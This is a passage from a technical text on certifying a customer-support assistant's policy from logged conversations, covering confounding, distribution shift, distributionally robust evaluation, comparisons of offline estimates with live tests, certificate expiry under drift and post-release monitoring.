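The log helped when the experiment had 20 randomized outcomes but not when it had 200. Even the benefit at 20 is uncertain, because chance differences between runs may be nearly as large. The loss of the method that uses only the experiment fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew, even though the log's size can't affect that method.

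Good recommendations also did not guarantee good value estimates, which certification requires. The method that estimated the models' average scores most accurately was the worst at recommending models. It used the log only to find useful features of the summaries, then learned the scores from the experiment.

*CIVeX* (2026) tests methods that use confounded logs to decide whether a language-model agent should carry out an action. As the hidden confounding grew stronger, one baseline's rate of wrongly executed actions rose from 0% to 45.6%. The paper's own method made no such errors, but under the benchmark's adversarial confounding it approved no actions unless it also had data from an experiment.

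## Distribution shift between pilot, log and release

Randomizing some of the actions removes confounding, but even a randomized log covers only the users in it. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* that standard off-policy evaluation predicts outcomes for new individuals who come from the same process as the log. The procedure of Rose and colleagues relies on the full study drawing on the same population as the pilot, and on the released policy serving that population too.

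### Two gaps and three kinds of change

A difference between the pilot and the log mainly affects power. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4 in the pilot but 0.45 in the full log, the study has 83% power instead of 90%. A fixed policy no better than the baseline still passes only 5% of the time, because the final test uses the log's own standard deviation. If the company learns and tests the policy on the same records, a misleading pilot can also weaken the protection against false certification, because the pilot determines the sample size meant to make the learned policy near-optimal.

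A gap between the log and the release undermines the certificate, because a test result that is correct for the logged population can be wrong for the users who get the policy. In the depression study, the pilot was drawn at random from the archive, which rules out a gap between the pilot and the log. But the archive's patients started treatment between 2008 and 2018, and a policy learned from them would treat later patients.

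Either gap can involve three kinds of change. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) calls the first two *covariate shift* and *concept drift*.

| What changes | Example for the support assistant | What the company can see before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who the users are (covariate shift) | More new customers | The contexts of current conversations |
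| How outcomes depend on actions (concept drift) | Human agents become slower | Past changes, by comparing outcomes from different months |
| How users behave because the policy is new | Users learn which words get them a human | Nothing, unless some users already have the policy |

Even past changes in outcomes are hard to detect. To detect a drop of 0.02 between the first and second halves of a log with 90% power, each half needs about 6,850 independent outcomes. The 19,200-conversation log that the company needed with fifty-fifty randomization at two decisions has only 4,800 rated outcomes in total.

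### When the mix of users changes

Suppose new users account for 10% of conversations in the log but 40% at release. The new policy raises the mean outcome by 0.06 among old users and lowers it by 0.03 among new ones. Its gain in the log is $0.9\times0.06-0.1\times0.03=0.051$, which is above the margin of 0.04. At release the gain is only $0.6\times0.06-0.4\times0.03=0.024$. A test on 19,200 conversations from the log would still pass the policy 98% of the time.

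The company can correct for this by *reweighting* the log. Each new user's conversation counts $0.4/0.1=4$ times and each old user's counts $0.6/0.9=2/3$ times. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the variance grows by the average squared weight,

$$0.1\times 4^2+0.9\times\left(\tfrac23\right)^2=1.6+0.4=2,$$

so the required sample size doubles from 19,200 to 38,400 conversations. New users contribute four fifths of the variance, so adding only old users' conversations soon stops helping. However many of those the company has, it needs at least 3,072 conversations from new users.

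A planner who uses a pilot should keep the pilot's mix of users when resampling and apply the weights in each simulated analysis. Drawing resamples with 40% new users would hide the doubling, because the real log will still contain only 10%.

The baseline needs the same correction. Suppose the present policy averages 0.71 among old users and 0.61 among new ones, which gives an overall average of 0.70 in the log but 0.67 at release. The new policy's reweighted value of 0.694 looks like a loss compared with 0.70, but it is a gain of 0.024 over the 0.67 expected at release. The company should therefore reweight the difference between the two policies.

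A change in the mix of users can also move a near-optimal policy further from the optimum. The learned policy for the support assistant could fall short of the optimum by up to 0.012. If the entire shortfall comes from new users, it could reach 0.048 at release, when their share is four times as large. Blanchet and colleagues also point out that when a company restricts itself to simple policies, such as small decision trees, the best tree for one mix of users may not be the best for another, even if every user responds exactly as before.

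Certifying the policy separately for each group would protect against any change in the mix. Certifying it for new users alone takes 19,200 conversations at the same margin, which requires logging 192,000 in total. Keeping the present policy for new users needs less data and gives a gain of 0.036 at release.

Reweighting changes how much each group of users counts, but it takes each group's average outcome from the log, so it cannot correct for a new product that makes everyone's problems harder. It also fails if the new users at release differ from the logged ones in ways the company did not record, for example because they come from another country.

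### The worst case within a stated distance

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* that the first two kinds of change should be treated differently. A company can often observe the contexts of its future users and correct for them directly. It cannot observe how outcomes will change, so it has to consider the worst case.

*Distributionally robust evaluation* computes the lowest value a policy could have in any population within a stated distance of the logged one. Blanchet and colleagues measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(P\Vert P_0)=\mathbb E_P[\log(dP/dP_0)]$, where $P_0$ is the logged population and $P$ the new one. With a radius $\delta$, the robust value is

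$$V_\delta(d)=\inf_{P:\,D(P\Vert P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb E_P[Y^*(d)] .$$

Searching over all populations looks impossible, but the problem reduces to a single number $\alpha>0$. Write $Y$ for $Y^*(d)$. Jensen's inequality gives, for every $P$ within the radius,

$$\log\mathbb E_{P_0}\!\left[e^{-Y/\alpha}\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_P\!\left[-\frac{Y}{\alpha}-\log\frac{dP}{dP_0}\right]\ \ge\ -\frac{\mathbb E_P[Y]}{\alpha}-\delta ,$$

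and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_P[Y]\ \ge\ -\alpha\log\mathbb E_{P_0}\!\left[e^{-Y/\alpha}\right]-\alpha\delta .$$

The right side involves only the logged population, so the company can estimate it with inverse propensity weights. The best choice of $\alpha$ makes the bound exact. In the worst population, each outcome's frequency is its logged frequency times a factor proportional to $e^{-Y/\alpha}$, so bad outcomes are more common. For a small radius $\delta$, the value falls by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$.

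Suppose under the new policy the assistant solves 66.2% of the logged problems, humans solve 17.8% and 16% remain unsolved, which gives the policy a value of 0.751. The last column below uses the large-sample variance that Blanchet and colleagues derive for their estimator.

| Radius $\delta$ | Worst value | Advantage left over 0.70 | Records needed for 90% power, relative to no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
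| 0 | 0.751 | 0.051 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.734 | 0.034 | 2.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.713 | 0.013 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | none | no number is enough |
| 0.05 | 0.626 | none | no number is enough |

The advantage disappears at a radius of 0.009, but the change from 10% to 40% new users alone has a divergence of 0.31. At a radius of 0.31, the worst-case value is 0.42, although the policy's actual value at release is 0.694. The bound is this low because it covers every population within that radius, including ones where failures become far more common among old users.

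Random shifts usually do much less harm than the worst shift of the same size. In a simulation by Blanchet and colleagues with a radius of 0.2, a policy had a worst-case value of 0.117, but its lowest value over 100 random shifts of that size was 0.246. Learning a robust policy, meaning one learned for the worst case, helped only a little. As the radius rose from 0.02 to 0.40, the worst-case value fell from 0.214 to 0.060 for an ordinary policy and from 0.216 to 0.065 for a robust one.

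The analyst chooses the radius, as with $\Gamma$ in a sensitivity analysis for confounding. Blanchet and colleagues estimated it from an experiment on 180,002 voters in Michigan, fewer than half of whom received a letter encouraging them to vote. They repeatedly split the cities into two sets and estimated the divergence between them, which was below 0.2 in about 90% of the splits. They then held out each of the 101 cities in turn, learned policies on the other 100, and tested them on the held-out city. The outcome was whether a person voted, minus the cost of the letter. The fifth percentile of the cities' scores was −0.110 with the ordinary policy and −0.079 with a policy learned for a radius of 0.2. At a radius of 0.4, one of the learned policies sent almost no letters, because doing nothing had the least variable outcome.

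Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, note that KL divergence also excludes populations containing anything absent from the log. If the log has no business customers, populations that include them are excluded however large the radius is.

*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how far people or outcomes must move to turn one population into the other. It sets separate radii for the mix of users and for outcomes, and the analyst decides how much each move counts. If turning an old user into a new one counts as 1, a radius of 0.3 allows exactly the shift in the example, and the worst value is 0.694 instead of 0.42. If moving an outcome counts as the distance moved, adding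 an outcome radius of 0.01 lowers the worst value to 0.684. The present policy averages 0.67 with this mix of users, so a fixed baseline of 0.70 would be misleading here too.

Robustness to a changing mix of users takes more data. The error bound of Luong and colleagues contains a coefficient that accounts for worst-case mixes dominated by users who are rare in the log, and the required number of records grows with the square of that coefficient. They prove that no method can avoid this increase in general. Their confidence limits are also very wide. With two kinds of user, two actions and 95% confidence, the limit for one action in one group lies $2.85/\sqrt m$ from the estimate after $m$ outcomes. The ordinary one-sided limit lies $0.66/\sqrt m$ away when the standard deviation is 0.4, so equal precision takes about 19 times as many records. Their limits are wider partly because they hold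 at any sample size and for all groups and actions at once.

### When users respond to the policy itself

A user's recorded reply responds to what the old policy did on the previous turn. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interactions with language models, distinguishes static evaluation, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive evaluation, where the model's response changes what comes next. Only interactive evaluation measures a policy over a whole conversation.

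Suppose 40% of users sound frustrated in their reply when the assistant answers without searching the help pages, and 20% do when it searches first. The assistant's second answer solves the problem for 80% of calm users and 50% of frustrated ones. If the logging policy searched 5% of the time, 39% of the recorded replies are frustrated. An analyst who uses those replies to evaluate the second turn of a new policy that always searches predicts a success rate of 68%. The new policy would reach 74%, because it would leave fewer users frustrated. This error is larger than the margin of 0.04, and in other cases it could make the new policy look better than it is.

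Weighting whole trajectories solves this problem when the new policy's first action is in the log, since it keeps only the replies that followed that action. If the first action is new, there is no overlap, and the log has no replies to weight. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) gives the example of a flight-booking dataset in which human agents always book the correct ticket, whereas a model may often fail. A log of the human agents contains no customer reactions to a wrong booking.

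Users can also change their habits between conversations. Once they learn that the new policy hands over any message containing the word "urgent", many may start writing it, and the handovers will go to less urgent problems. Trajectory weights do not correct for this if each trajectory is one conversation, because the users in the log had little experience with the new policy.

The company could treat a user's whole history as the trajectory. If it randomizes two fifty-fifty decisions separately in each of five conversations, only one user in $4^5=1{,}024$ experiences the new policy throughout. If it randomizes both decisions once per user and keeps the results for all five conversations, one user in four does. Even then, users may behave differently once everyone has the policy and can tell each other how it works.

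A live test also captures users' responses, but only while it runs. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that such tests usually take weeks and can give users a worse experience. For the support assistant, a live comparison with half the users on each policy takes about 19,200 conversations, as many as the fifty-fifty log. The company can use the log, however, to evaluate many policies.

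### Offline estimates compared with live results

The payments company Adyen has checked offline estimates against about a year of live tests. Its recommender system adjusts payment requests so that banks are more likely to authorize them. According to Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, 58% of the company's A/B tests had been flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of testing a year. For each completed test, Egg estimated the result from logged data and compared it with the live result:

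| Estimator | Correlation with live results |
|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting, plain or normalized | Above 0.8 in every week |
| Outcome regression | Negative |
| Doubly robust | Near zero |

Egg suggests that a poor outcome model explains both failures. With correct propensities, a wrong outcome model doesn't bias the doubly robust estimator, so it can fully explain that estimator's failure only if it made the estimates very noisy. An implementation error is another possible cause. Whatever the cause, a company should not assume that the theoretically better estimator will be better on its own data.

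The high correlation shows that weighting ranked the variants well, but certification also needs accurate estimates. If every estimate were 0.05 too high, the correlation would be the same and many useless policies would pass. Adyen also has far more data than most companies. The variance of the weighting estimates mostly disappeared at about a million transactions, and the support company would need 48 years to log that many conversations at 400 a week.

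Adyen uses offline estimates to choose variants for live tests. Egg considers it worse to discard a good variant than to let a bad one through, because the live test will catch the bad one. For a company that releases a policy without a live test, letting a bad one through is worse, so Adyen's results do not directly support certifying a policy from logs alone.

Comparisons of offline estimates with observed results often provide little evidence about drift. The 2020 study of mobile-game advertisements in *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, for instance, compared predicted and actual click rates within a single seven-day A/B test. This checks the estimator but does not show whether next month's users will resemble this month's. Alves and colleagues tested their offline-trained policies in a simulator with the same outcome probabilities as the log, which they call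 a best case rather than a realistic model of drift. OpenAI's replay forecasts are an exception, because Williams and colleagues compared them with conversations after a real release.

### An expiry date for the certificate

If outcomes drift, a certificate should expire. Suppose the company assumes that the policy's gain can fall by at most $r$ per week. It collects $n$ conversations at a rate of $\lambda$ per week, so the average record is $n/(2\lambda)$ weeks old when logging ends. If $\hat g$ is the estimated gain and its standard error is $s/\sqrt n$, the gain that the company can certify on that day is

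$$\hat g-\frac{1.645\,s}{\sqrt n}-\frac{r\,n}{2\lambda}.$$

A larger log reduces the second term but increases the third. The table shows the result for an estimated gain of 0.051, 400 conversations a week and a possible decline of 0.005 a month, with no change in the mix of users:

| Weeks of logging | Conversations | Allowance for sampling error | Allowance for drift | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
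| 16 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 26 | 10,400 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 48 | 19,200 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 96 | 38,400 | 0.016 | 0.055 | −0.020 |

Collecting data for more than about 26 weeks weakens the certificate. Even the best certificate is valid for only about a month after release. A company with 100 times the traffic could collect 19,200 conversations in half a week, and its certificate would be valid for nearly six months.

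Delayed outcomes shorten this further. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where the outcome that matters is a customer action that may come weeks later. If the support company had to wait six weeks for each outcome, the possible decline would be 0.007, more than any certified gain in the table.

The rate $r$ is an assumption about the future. Past tests can suggest a value but can't rule out a sudden change, so the certificate should end at once after an event such as a new model version, a new system prompt or a major product change.

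The company can also limit the certificate to a range of user mixes. The gain is $0.06-0.09s$ when new users account for a share $s$ of conversations, so it falls below the margin of 0.04 at 22% and becomes a loss at 67%. But a log of 19,200 conversations has only 1,920 from new users, and the estimated gain for them has a standard error of 0.043. If the estimates equal the true gains and nothing drifts, the lower confidence limit stays above zero only up to a share of about 34%, so the certificate would not cover the 40% expected at release.

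### Monitoring after release

Changes in the mix of users are the easiest to monitor. From one week of 400 conversations, the company can estimate the share of new users to within about 5 percentage points, so it would quickly notice a rise from 10% to 40%.

Changes in outcomes take much longer to detect. The old policy's results can also drift, so the company should keep a random share of users on it for comparison. With 10% of users on the old policy, the smallest difference between the policies that 12 weeks of data can detect with 90% power is 0.13. With half of the users on each policy, it is 0.08. At this level of traffic, monitoring can detect a serious failure within a few months, but not the loss of a 0.04 gain.

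Choosing actions by a faster signal can worsen the true outcome, even when the signal and the outcome are correlated. Lee and colleagues simulated a quick signal that had a correlation of 0.77 with the true outcome across individual users. Choosing the message with the best average signal reduced the true outcome by 50% compared with choosing at random, because the signal was most inflated for the worst message. They recommend checking that the signal and the outcome rank the actions in the same order, and repeating the check periodically in case the relationship changes. In their protocol, a candidate that passes every offline check qualifies only for a live test.
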